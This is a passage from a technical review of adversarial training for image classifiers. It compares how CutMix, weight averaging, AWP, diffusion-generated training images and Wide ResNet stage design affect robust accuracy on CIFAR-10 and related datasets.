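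The approximation is a weak point in this argument. Adversarially trained networks tend to respond almost linearly to small changes in the image, but the committee argument depends on linearity in the parameters.

In the training curves, robust accuracy declined after the learning rate drop for models trained with Pad and Crop or with Cutout, but held steady for those trained with MixUp or CutMix. If the hypothesis is right, averaging should help MixUp and CutMix most.

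### The two-by-two comparison

The runs in the next table train a WRN-28-10 with SiLU activations using TRADES, for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512. The weight average has a decay rate of 0.999.

| Augmentation | No averaging | Averaging | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| Pad and Crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| CutMix | about 52.53% | 57.50% | about 4.97 |

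Rebuffi and colleagues plot the CutMix score without weight averaging but do not print the number. It can be calculated from another experiment, in which they averaged the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks. They report that this scored 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one network, so one network must score 52.53%.

The interaction between CutMix and averaging is then

I = 57.50 − 52.53 − 54.44 + 53.66 = 4.19 points

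Testing each change alone would have given −1.13 points for CutMix and +0.78 for weight averaging, which suggests that combining them would cause a small loss. Together they gained 3.84 points, well above the 1.2 or so that noise could produce. The earlier studies were therefore right about augmentation in their own recipes, but they could not have found this gain by changing one thing at a time.

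The size of the interaction depends on how CutMix chooses its patches. When the patch size was fixed instead of random, weight averaging added 3.14 points, so the interaction fell to 2.36. Averaging added 2.05 points to Cutout and up to 5.79 to MixUp. These gains fit the hypothesis, since Pad-and-Crop and Cutout are the two augmentations that overfit.

The row without augmentation does not fit this explanation. A network trained without augmentation should overfit most, so its checkpoints should differ most in quality, yet it gains more from averaging than the other two. Averaging may also help in a simpler way. While the learning rate is high, each update overshoots, and averaging cancels some of the resulting noise. A network that overfits as soon as the learning rate falls could get much of its improvement this way, before memorisation begins. Nobody has tested this second explanation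 here, but averaging also added about six points to the weak baseline in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

In the same row, the standard augmentation (plain cropping, probably with the usual mirror flips) adds 11.39 points without averaging and 4.70 with it. The gains from cropping and averaging partly overlap, with an interaction of −6.69 points, whereas CutMix and averaging reinforce each other.

### Evidence for the committee account

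The best averaging length differs between the two augmentations. A decay rate of 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates, or ten epochs at this batch size. With CutMix, longer averages were always better, up to 0.999, the highest rate tested. With Pad and Crop, the best rate was 0.9925, which covers little more than one epoch. The committee account predicts this difference, because a longer average includes more checkpoints of unequal quality when the network overfits. Since the best rates differ, the standard rate of 0.999 favours CutMix, and its 3.06-point lead over Pad and Crop is probably somewhat too large.

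Rebuffi and colleagues also checked whether equally robust checkpoints make different errors. They took three checkpoints with nearly the same robust accuracy from one CutMix run without weight averaging. Of the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. A majority vote would correct those errors but lose the images that only one checkpoint gets right, so 888 is not the net gain. They give no such count for Pad and Crop, so it is unclear whether CutMix makes checkpoints more diverse or only keeps them equally good.

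The experiment with pairs of networks supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than the paper suggests. Combining two Pad and Crop networks gave 55.69%, which the paper reports as an improvement over 54.44%. That baseline used weight averaging, but the CutMix baseline did not. If the Pad and Crop pair also lacked averaging, its gain over a single network without averaging is 2.03 points, rather than 1.25. CutMix still gains more from pairing (3.82 points), but the difference shrinks from 2.57 points to 1.79.

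### Results on other networks and datasets

CutMix also helped on most other networks and datasets. All of these runs use averaging.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Pad and Crop | CutMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 2.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 3.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 |
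| CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit | WRN-28-10 | 72.56% | 76.12% | 3.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | 1.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 21.83% | 23.83% | 2.00 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% | 0.49 |

The 60.07% robust accuracy was a record for training without extra images, and AutoAttack gave the same figure. The gain on SVHN is within noise. Rebuffi and colleagues expected little improvement on that dataset because its house-number photographs often contain several digits, which makes them poorly suited to CutMix.

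On CIFAR-10, CutMix raised the clean accuracy of the Wide ResNets by 1.2 to 2.0 points but lowered it by 2.55 points for ResNet-18 and 1.33 points for ResNet-34. Small networks may lack the capacity to learn both the pasted images and the ordinary ones.

These results show that CutMix is useful alongside weight averaging in many settings. Determining whether the interaction between the two is equally widespread would require the same runs without averaging.

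### Automatic augmentation, retuned

Averaging and tuning also changed the results for automatic augmentation. With averaging, AutoAugment reached 55.68% on WRN-28-10. RandAugment reached 55.46% after a search over twelve settings. Both are about one point above Pad and Crop, whereas in 2020 RandAugment was more than three points below it.

Some of RandAugment's transformations are harmful in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks with one transformation at a time and compared validation scores at two strengths. Robust accuracy was 5.2 to 6.8 points below that of the median transformation when colours were inverted, up to 4.2 points below with posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels), and up to 2.2 points below with solarizing (inverting only the bright pixels). Without these three, RandAugment reached 56.51%. Adding CutMix raised this to 58.09%, only 0.59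 points above CutMix alone. Because 58.09% was the best result of another twelve-setting search, it is weak evidence that the combination improves on CutMix.

AutoAugment can lower robust accuracy even when the weights are averaged. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) tested it in a recipe that averages the weights, and robust accuracy fell from 50.00% to 48.11% on ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WRN-34-10. Their recipe trains with two attack steps instead of ten and gradually raises the perturbation limit, so several differences could explain why their result disagrees with DeepMind's.

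Addepalli and colleagues explain the loss with a general bound on learning from one kind of data and testing on another:

test error ≤ training error + ½ · (distance between the two kinds of data) + λ

Here the training error is the error on augmented images, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single network can reach on augmented and test images. More varied images reduce overfitting, but strong colour changes increase the distance between the augmented and test images. Adversarial training makes this problem worse because attacks work on pixel values, which colour changes alter most. λ is also larger for a small network.

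To fix this, they train on cropped and AutoAugmented images together but give each kind its own batch normalisation layers. At test time the network uses only the normalisation layers for cropped images. The variety of AutoAugment can then improve the shared parameters without distorting the statistics for ordinary images.

### Augmentation without averaging

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argued that averaging is not necessary if the augmentation is varied enough and its strength suits the network. They measured strength, which they call hardness, with a network trained on unaugmented images:

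hardness = robust accuracy on the original test images / robust accuracy on the augmented test images

For example, the network scored 46.93% on the original images, so an augmentation that reduces this to 30% has a hardness of 1.56.

In their experiments, moderate hardness reduced robust overfitting and raised robust accuracy, but usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Beyond a certain hardness, both accuracies fell. More variety at the same hardness generally improved both. The best hardness depended strongly on the network. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide on the very narrow WRN-34-1 and 20 pixels wide on a ResNet-18 variant, so a default setting could easily miss the gain.

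They then designed an augmentation called IDBH (improved diversity and balanced hardness), which flips the image, crops a random region and moves it to a random position, changes the colour or shape, and erases a random rectangle. Their results show that strong augmentation can work without weight averaging. Without it, IDBH raised AutoAttack accuracy on the ResNet-18 variant from 48.21% to 50.74%, and even the last IDBH checkpoint, at 49.99%, beat the best Pad and Crop checkpoint. On WRN-34-10, accuracy rose from 53.42% to 55.83%, although they had not tuned the augmentation for that network.

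*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) also supports the idea that variety helps. It used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Only one of RandAugment's transformations helped by itself, but robust accuracy rose steadily as more were added to the pool, even ones that were harmful alone. DeepMind had gained a point by removing transformations that were harmful alone, so the best pool may depend on the dataset and training recipe.

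Li and Spratling also ran the full comparison of averaging and augmentation, with three runs per setting. These are their results for the ResNet-18 variant. The last column shows how far robust accuracy fell by the end of training without averaging.

| Augmentation | No averaging | Averaging | Gain from averaging | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and Crop | 48.21% | 49.18% | 0.97 | 5.74 |
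| Cutout | 49.18% | 50.18% | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 50.57% | 0.84 | 1.65 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 49.53% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83% | 49.25% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| IDBH, weaker version | 50.34% | 51.73% | 1.39 | 1.40 |

(TrivialAugment picks one transformation and its strength at random.)

The interaction between CutMix and averaging is −0.13 points here, compared with about +4.2 in DeepMind's experiment. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.4 points for the −0.13 estimate, so noise cannot explain the difference. The table also contradicts the hypothesis that steady checkpoints make averaging more useful, because AutoAugment and TrivialAugment had the smallest late declines but gained least from averaging.

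With averaging, both studies find that CutMix helps on ResNet-18, with gains of 1.39 and 1.76 points. They differ on its effect without averaging, for several possible reasons. Li and Spratling used a smaller network and the plain loss instead of TRADES. They also tuned CutMix so that most patches are either tiny or cover nearly the whole image. This milder version still overfits by 1.65 points, so even under DeepMind's hypothesis it should not make averaging much more useful. A score for DeepMind's version on ResNet-18 without averaging would help separate these explanations, but Rebuffi and colleagues do not report one.

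AutoAugment is also an example of how a weak attack can exaggerate the benefit of augmentation. Another group had reported that it greatly improved robustness under PGD. Li and Spratling reproduced the improvement, but under AutoAttack the final AutoAugment checkpoint was only 0.5 points above the best Pad and Crop checkpoint.

### Flat loss surfaces as a rival account

In 2021, Chen and colleagues proposed a different explanation for why averaging helps, arguing that it leads to a flatter loss surface, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss on attacked images. Such a solution should generalise better, because the loss surface for test images resembles a slightly shifted version of the one for training images. A sharp minimum is more likely to have a high loss after the shift.

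Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method that gave the 2020 paper its title, seeks flat regions directly. It minimises the loss under the worst small change v to the parameters:

minimise over θ: max over v of L(θ + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ in every layer l

L is the loss on attacked images, and γ limits the change relative to the size of each layer's parameters. Each training step has four parts:

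1. Attack the images as usual.
2. Shift the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, up to the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted parameters.
4. Undo the shift and update the original parameters with that gradient.

In Li and Spratling's runs on the ResNet-18 variant with Pad and Crop, AWP raised the best checkpoint from 48.21% to 50.57% and the last one from 42.46% to 49.95%.

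*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a strong correlation between flatness and robustness on test images across many models. This does not establish that flatness causes robustness, since less overfitting could produce both. More flatness is also not always better. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight perturbations slightly improved the best robust accuracy and large ones reduced it, and attributes AWP's gain mainly to less robust overfitting.

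If averaging and AWP work in similar ways, each should add less when the other is present. Gowal and colleagues suspected this in 2020. We can test it using Li and Spratling's results with IDBH on the ResNet-18 variant.

| | No averaging | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Without AWP | 50.34% | 51.73% |
| With AWP | 52.27% | 52.46% |

Weight averaging adds 1.39 points without AWP but only 0.19 with it, an interaction of −1.20 points. The spread between runs gives a standard error of about 0.2, so noise is unlikely to explain the overlap between the two methods' gains. On WRN-34-10, averaging added only 0.28 points when combined with AWP.

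This result is hard to reconcile with the committee account. With AWP, robust accuracy fell by only 0.06 points between the best checkpoint and the last, so on that account averaging should have been especially useful. The account could still hold if checkpoints trained with AWP make nearly the same errors, but testing that would require a count like DeepMind's 888. The flatness account explains the overlap more simply, although it does not by itself predict that CutMix would make averaging so much more useful on a Wide ResNet.

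Recent papers have not settled the question. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* lists both augmentation and flatness methods as remedies for robust overfitting. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) repeats DeepMind's condition that weight averaging is effective when robust accuracy holds steady.

A similar condition applies when the average guides training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a single-step training method that monitors robustness and resets the network towards its running average when necessary. The reset works only if the average is still robust, so the method adds loss terms to keep it robust. Constantly pulling the parameters towards the average, even with moderate strength, destroyed training because it also undid useful learning.

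## Training on generated images

CutMix adds variety, but most of its images still resemble the training images they come from. Rebuffi and colleagues also tried entirely new images from a generative model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Adding a million of these images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy on WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 60.73%, about twice the gain from CutMix. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues then studied why this works. Later groups raised the scores further with better generators, more images and longer training.

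### Sampling, labelling and mixing

The best generator in these first experiments was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Such a model learns to remove random noise from images. To create a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The full method has three steps:

1. Train the generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training set.
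2. Sample 100,000 images per class, using the classifier's predictions as labels.
3. Fill every training batch with original and generated images in a fixed ratio, attack both kinds and train as usual.

The training loss becomes

α · (loss on attacked original images) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked generated images)

where α is the share of original images, usually 0.3. Over 800 epochs, the length that Rebuffi and colleagues give, the network uses each original image 240 times and each generated image 28 times. (The later paper gives 400 epochs for the same score, which would halve both numbers.)

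The runs with generated images also used larger batches and a shorter weight average than the baseline. DeepMind's 2020 study found that larger batches helped little without extra images, so the images probably account for most of the 6.29-point gain. Training on the generated images alone gave higher robust accuracy than training on the originals alone.

### Which generators help

Other generators helped much less. BigGAN, which trains a generator and a network that detects fakes against each other, added 1.55 points. VDVAE, which compresses images into codes and turns random codes into images, added 1.07 points.

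To explain the difference, both papers applied the closest-match test from the CutMix experiments to 10,000 images from each generator, comparing features computed by an image network instead of raw pixels. Ideally, the training set, the test set and the generated images would each supply a third of the closest matches. Too many matches in the training set indicate copying, while too many among the generated images indicate that they are unrealistic or too similar to one another.

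The table shows the results of Gowal and colleagues, who added StyleGAN2, a more recent relative of BigGAN, and a very crude generator described below. FID (Fréchet inception distance) is the usual measure of image quality. It summarises the features of real and generated images by their means μ and covariances Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Lower values are better.

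| Generator | Closest match in training set | In test set | Among generated images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Gaussian model | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 117.6 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 26.4 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 13.8 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 2.6 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 3.2 | 60.73% |

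The nearest-neighbour test ranks all five generators in the same order as the robust accuracy of the models trained on their images, while FID puts StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM. But the test does not predict the size of the gain, since StyleGAN2 and DDPM have similar neighbour shares and yet differ by 2.56 points in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues suspect that StyleGAN2 memorised a few training images, because its images match the training set slightly more often than the test set. The difference is 0.9 points, which chance could easily produce with 10,000 samples.

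The test also fails when used to compare generated images with augmentation. In the version that Rebuffi and colleagues used, BigGAN images were more evenly spread among the three sources than CutMix images, but CutMix added 3.06 points, twice as much as BigGAN.

### Why blurry images can help

The crude generator fits a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of the 5,000 training images in each class and samples from it. The samples are extremely blurry, but making them 20% of each batch raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. This gain is only slightly larger than the noise for this baseline, and it is the best result from several ratios. However, every share from 10% to 50% gave some improvement, which makes a real effect more likely.

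Gowal and colleagues explain this with a theoretical argument. A network with unlimited capacity could learn from generated images as well as from real ones under three conditions:

- The labelling classifier is right on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

The generated images need not be realistic on the whole. A real network has limited capacity, so the share used on unrealistic images also matters.

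They tested the first condition by labelling the DDPM images with a classifier that was 74.47% accurate instead of 95.68%. Robust accuracy fell from 60.73% to 58.15% on WRN-28-10 and from 63.58% to 59.83% on WRN-70-16. The poorer labels removed less than half of the gain on the smaller network and more than half on the larger one.

A second experiment tested the effect of network capacity. BigGAN images served as the real data, with 10,000 unseen ones as the test set. The training images were 99% blurry samples and 1% BigGAN images, drawn from a varying number of classes. Robust accuracy rose with more classes, but small networks benefited much less. With all ten classes, WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than ResNet-18. A large network can apparently learn a great deal from a few realistic images among many poor ones.

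### CutMix when images are added

Generated images replace most of what CutMix contributes. The table compares CutMix with Pad and Crop in DeepMind's runs, all with weight averaging.

| Network | Added images | Pad and Crop | CutMix | Effect of CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million from DDPM | 60.73% | 60.73% | 0.00 |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 from the web | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 |
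| WRN-70-16 | None | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million from DDPM | 63.58% | 64.20% | +0.62 |
| WRN-70-16 | 500,000 from the web | 65.88% | 66.56% | +0.68 |

The effect of CutMix was 3.06 points lower with the DDPM images than without them on the small network, and 2.28 points lower on the large one. Both reduce overfitting by adding variety, so each helps less when the other is present. The larger network may still gain a little from CutMix, since both of its results show a gain, but neither gain is large enough on its own to distinguish from noise. CutMix was more useful alongside DDPM images under the Euclidean limit, where it added 1.32 points on WRN-28-10 and 2.07 on WRN-70-16.

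*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested more augmentations on WRN-28-10 with a million images from a newer diffusion model. Five runs with the standard augmentation averaged 63.35%, with a spread of 0.12 points, so a single run needs to differ from that average by about 0.4 points to stand out from run-to-run noise.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy |
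|---|---|
| Pad and Crop | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 62.81% |

None of the other augmentations beat the standard one, including IDBH, which Li and Spratling had designed for adversarial training. CutMix and AutoAugment probably do make results worse, and the other differences are noise. Wang and colleagues then left CutMix out of their WRN-70-16 models too, without testing it there, although DeepMind's results suggest that CutMix would be most likely to help in this larger network.

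### Better generators

The newer generator is the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), which produces better images in about 20 denoising steps. With a million EDM images, WRN-28-10 reached 63.96%, compared with 60.73% for the DDPM run with the same batch size and number of epochs.

Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps. They also compared class-conditional and unconditional EDMs. A class-conditional model takes a class as input, so each image comes with its label, while a separate classifier must label the images from an unconditional model.

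| Denoising steps | FID, conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.5 | 57.78% | 37.8 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Even the poor images generated in five steps raise the score by more than three points over training without generated images. AutoAttack accuracy in the five-step rows is slightly above the paper's PGD-40 accuracy, which is implausible, so those two scores may be a little too high. Using ten steps gives most of the remaining gain, and reducing FID below about 2.5 adds half a point.

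The conditional model leads by 0.6 to 0.9 points at every number of steps tested, although the two models have close FID values, so FID does not explain the lead. Training on conditional images made in 10 steps even gave slightly better results than training on unconditional images made in 20, despite the worse FID. More reliable labels are a plausible reason, since labels also affected robustness in DeepMind's experiment.

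Another test varied only the sampling procedure of one older diffusion model. As FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then to 2.98, robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then to 61.46%. DDPM images have an FID of about 3.2, so training on them with this recipe would probably give about 61.4%, two points below the 63.35% for EDM. If so, roughly a third of the 3.23-point difference between the published DDPM and EDM results comes from other differences between the two training setups.

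The value of a better generator also depends on the dataset. Replacing DDPM with EDM lowered FID by 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 4.84 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.95 on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 runs also differed in batch size and training length, while the SVHN runs did not.

Bartoldson and colleagues included image quality in their scaling laws. They generated seven sets of images with FIDs from 35.5 to 1.65 and used nearly every image only once. One of the laws predicts the loss under attack:

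loss = A / N^α + B (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E (1 + FID)^ε

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. With the published constants and the paper's conversion from loss to accuracy, improving FID from 2.48 to 1.65 raises predicted accuracy by about 0.7 points with 5 million images and 1.1 points with 30 million, so better images matter somewhat more in larger sets. The formula fits poorly when the worst images are included, so it describes good generators best.

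A generator may also have learned information that its images do not contain. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model. This improved robust accuracy by 2.44 points without generated images, 0.74 with a million and 0.55 with 20 million. The networks and training lengths differ, but the shrinking gain suggests that the features and the images provide some of the same information.

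Huang and colleagues also question whether image quality is the main reason generated images help. Networks trained on generated images need fewer feature dimensions to separate the classes, perhaps because these images are easier to classify than real ones. No experiment has yet tested the effects of ease of classification and image quality separately.

### More images need longer training

Wang and colleagues varied the number of images while keeping the training length at 400 epochs.

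| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Fall by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 9.08 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | None |
| 1 million | 63.35% | None |
| 5 million | 64.05% | None |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 0.02 |

Training on half a million generated images eliminated robust overfitting, which made early stopping unnecessary. Increasing the set to 50 million added only 1.77 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity, but the training length must also contribute. With a 3:7 ratio of original to generated images, 400 epochs of training use only 14 million generated images, so most of the 50 million go unused.

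Longer training did raise the plateau. These runs used 20 million images and batches of 2,048:

| Epochs | No generated images | 20 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.57% | 63.69% |
| 800 | 53.13% | 65.66% |
| 1,200 | not tested | 66.31% |
| 1,600 | not tested | 67.14% |
| 2,000 | not tested | 67.22% |
| 2,400 | not tested | 67.31% |

Doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs raised robustness by 1.97 points with generated images and lowered it by 1.44 points without them. Generated images therefore help more in long runs than in short ones, and part of their benefit is that they make longer training useful. After 1,600 epochs, the gains are within noise.

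At that training length, 5 million images gave 66.34%, 20 million gave 67.14% and 50 million gave 67.17%, so WRN-28-10 seems to gain nothing from more than about 20 million EDM images. Larger networks may need more. WRN-70-16 reached 65.54% with 1 million images, 67.92% with 5 million and 70.69% with 50 million, but training length also increased from 400 to 2,000 epochs across those runs, so the gains can't be attributed to the number of images alone.

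A fixed amount of computation can go into a larger network or more images. Bartoldson and colleagues used as much computation as the 70.69% model required, but they chose a network with less than a third as many parameters, WRN-82-8, and processed more images. Their model reached 71.59%. The images were also better and more varied, so the 0.90-point gain does not come from the smaller network and longer training alone.

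### Batch size, label smoothing and other settings

Large batches work well once there are enough images. With 5 million generated images and a fixed learning rate, Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 63.90% for batches of 128, 64.72% for 256, 65.21% for 512 and 65.50% for 2,048. Pang and colleagues had found that, without extra data, larger batches sharply reduced robustness at a fixed learning rate. One explanation is that larger batches reduce the total effect of weight decay, and this reduction does less harm when overfitting is no longer a problem.

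(The score for batches of 512 is 1.16 points higher than another run in the same paper with apparently identical settings. The batch-size runs probably used a longer schedule, but this should not affect the comparison among them.)

Bartoldson and colleagues tuned batch size and learning rate together in preliminary runs. They chose a batch size of 1,024 for sets of up to 10 million images and 2,048 for larger sets. The best learning rate fell from 0.3 for the smallest sets to 0.1 for 300 million images.

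Label smoothing gives a small benefit. On WRN-28-10, robust accuracy was 62.83% without it, 63.35% at a strength of 0.1 and 62.87% at 0.4. Smoothing at 0.1 also raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points. The half-point gain in robust accuracy is similar to what Pang and colleagues found without generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 0.1 throughout without testing other strengths.

Raising the weight β on the TRADES penalty from 3 to 8 hardly changed robust accuracy, which stayed between 63.03% and 63.35%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.83% to 90.25%. A weight of 2 raised clean accuracy to 92.46% but reduced robust accuracy to 62.32%.

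The best share of original images seems to shrink as the generated set grows. With 5 million generated images, a share of 20% beat 30% at all three training lengths tested, by at most 0.20 points. These differences are within noise, so either share is reasonable.

### Do generated images count as extra data?

RobustBench lists models trained on generated images among those that use no external data. This is right in the sense that, if the generator learned only from the original training set, its images contain no new observations of real objects. The generated images help because the generator learns patterns from the 50,000 originals that a classifier trained directly on those images does not learn as well.

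The original images can become almost unnecessary for training the classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on 300 million generated images and no originals, and it reached 71.7%, above the previous record of 71.07%. The originals still influenced the result, because the generators were trained on them.

Whether generated images count as extra data depends on what the generator was trained on. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 21.56% to 26.66%, but their generator was trained on all of ImageNet, which includes Tiny ImageNet. Using EDM, Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% with a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet and 31.30% with one trained on ImageNet. The two runs used different mixing ratios, but most of the gain from the ImageNet generator must come from data outside Tiny ImageNet. Of these two results, only the 23.40% belongs in a comparison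 without extra data.

Even in the strict setting, generated images require a lot of extra computation. Producing 5 million EDM images took about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs, and training WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs then took about 138 hours on the same hardware. Generated images can also add more than ten points without any change to the loss or the network, so a method that uses only the original images should be compared with others that do the same.

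### The leading score in late 2026

As of late 2026, the highest published CIFAR-10 score under AutoAttack appears to be 75.28%, which Amini and colleagues reported in *MeanSparse* (2024). They modified the 73.71% model of Bartoldson and colleagues rather than training a new network. The best score from a newly trained network appears to be 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%, which Wu, Song and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). One table in that paper gives 74.94% instead. The public leaderboard may be out of date, because *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, none of them published after 2024.

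The 74.97% model is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and learns how they relate. This version, ViT-L/2, has 302 million parameters and uses patches two pixels wide. Wu and colleagues trained it with TRADES for 10,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the 50 million EDM images from Wang and colleagues. They tested six ingredients separately, mostly on the smaller ViT-B/2.

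| Ingredient | Change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 2,000 to 6,000 epochs | 71.31% to 72.52% |
| Network size | ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs | 71.31% to 72.17% |
| Label smoothing | None to 0.1 | 70.52% to 71.07% |
| TRADES weight | 5 to 3 | 70.98% to 71.31% |
| Share of generated images | 80% to 90%, 1,000 epochs | 73.52% to 73.77% (PGD-40) |
| Optimiser | SGD to Lion, on WRN-28-10 | 67.31% to 67.42% |

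Training length had the largest effect. Extending the ViT-L/2 run from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs added another 2.80 points. The last four changes in the table each added about half a point or less. The optimiser matters much more for the transformer. ViT-B/2 reached a clean accuracy of only 75.06% with SGD, compared with 94.35% with Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each update.

The original images again added little beyond their use in training the generator. ViT-B/2's accuracy under PGD-40 was 56.85% when trained only on original images, 73.56% when trained only on generated images, and 73.77% when trained on the best mixture of the two.

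The 1.26-point lead of Wu and colleagues over Bartoldson and colleagues reflects combined changes to the network, optimiser, TRADES weight and label smoothing. Wu and colleagues did not vary the quality or number of generated images, or test weight averaging. Better images cannot explain the lead, because the earlier model by Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different images with a lower FID. Wu and colleagues could not test whether their transformer would also gain from those images, which were not yet public.

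## Network shape and activation functions

DeepMind tested network size by changing the overall depth and width of a Wide ResNet. Other groups moved layers and channels between its parts, redesigned its building blocks or replaced its ReLU activation. The largest of these studies, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022), covers more than 1,200 trained networks. Its best designs beat Wide ResNets that use the same amount of computation by about three points under a basic training recipe, but by only one to two points under stronger recipes. Smooth activation functions help only some networks.

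### Shrinking the last stage

A Wide ResNet has three stages, each a stack of blocks with two convolutions per block. A convolution slides small filters over the image and produces feature maps, or channels. From one stage to the next, the number of channels doubles and the resolution halves, from 32 by 32 positions to 16 by 16 and then 8 by 8.

A convolution's parameter count grows with the product of its input and output channels, so a block in the last stage has 16 times as many parameters as one in the first. The last-stage block applies its parameters at a sixteenth as many positions, so both blocks need about the same computation. The last stage therefore has about three-quarters of the parameters but uses only a third of the computation.

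Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether that last stage needs to be so large. They trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10, covering every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of its three stages. The standard network, with five blocks per stage, ranked 45th for robustness to a 20-step PGD attack. The most robust network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and half as many parameters as the standard one. Removing blocks from the first two stages lowered robustness. Removing them from the last stage raised it, but deleting that stage entirely lowered it by two points.

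Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. The preferred design keeps a width of 10 in the first two stages and reduces the last to 4. Doubling all three widths gives WRN-34-R, which has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12 (68 and 66 million). These are their AutoAttack scores:

| Training | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 |
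| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
| 500,000 extra photographs | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |

Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated the TRADES comparison with three runs per network and found a similar gain of 1.26 points. But WRN-34-R needs twice as many operations per image as the other network (19.1 billion against 9.6 billion), so some of the gain may come from the additional computation. The two networks have equal parameter counts, but WRN-34-R has more of its parameters in the stages where each one requires the most operations.

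Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their result through the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a network's output can change with its input. For a network with random, normally distributed weights, they derive the bound

L ≤ product over layers j of ( √hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ ) · σⱼ

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider and deeper networks have a larger bound, so an attack may be able to move their outputs further. The bound also suggests a reason why weight decay helps, since smaller weights mean a smaller σ.

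The formula treats all layers alike, so it does not explain why only the last stage should shrink. In the group's measurements, narrowing the second stage lowered the network's Lipschitz constant but also reduced robustness, since a more stable output helps little if the network has lost the capacity to classify correctly.

### Width and the TRADES penalty

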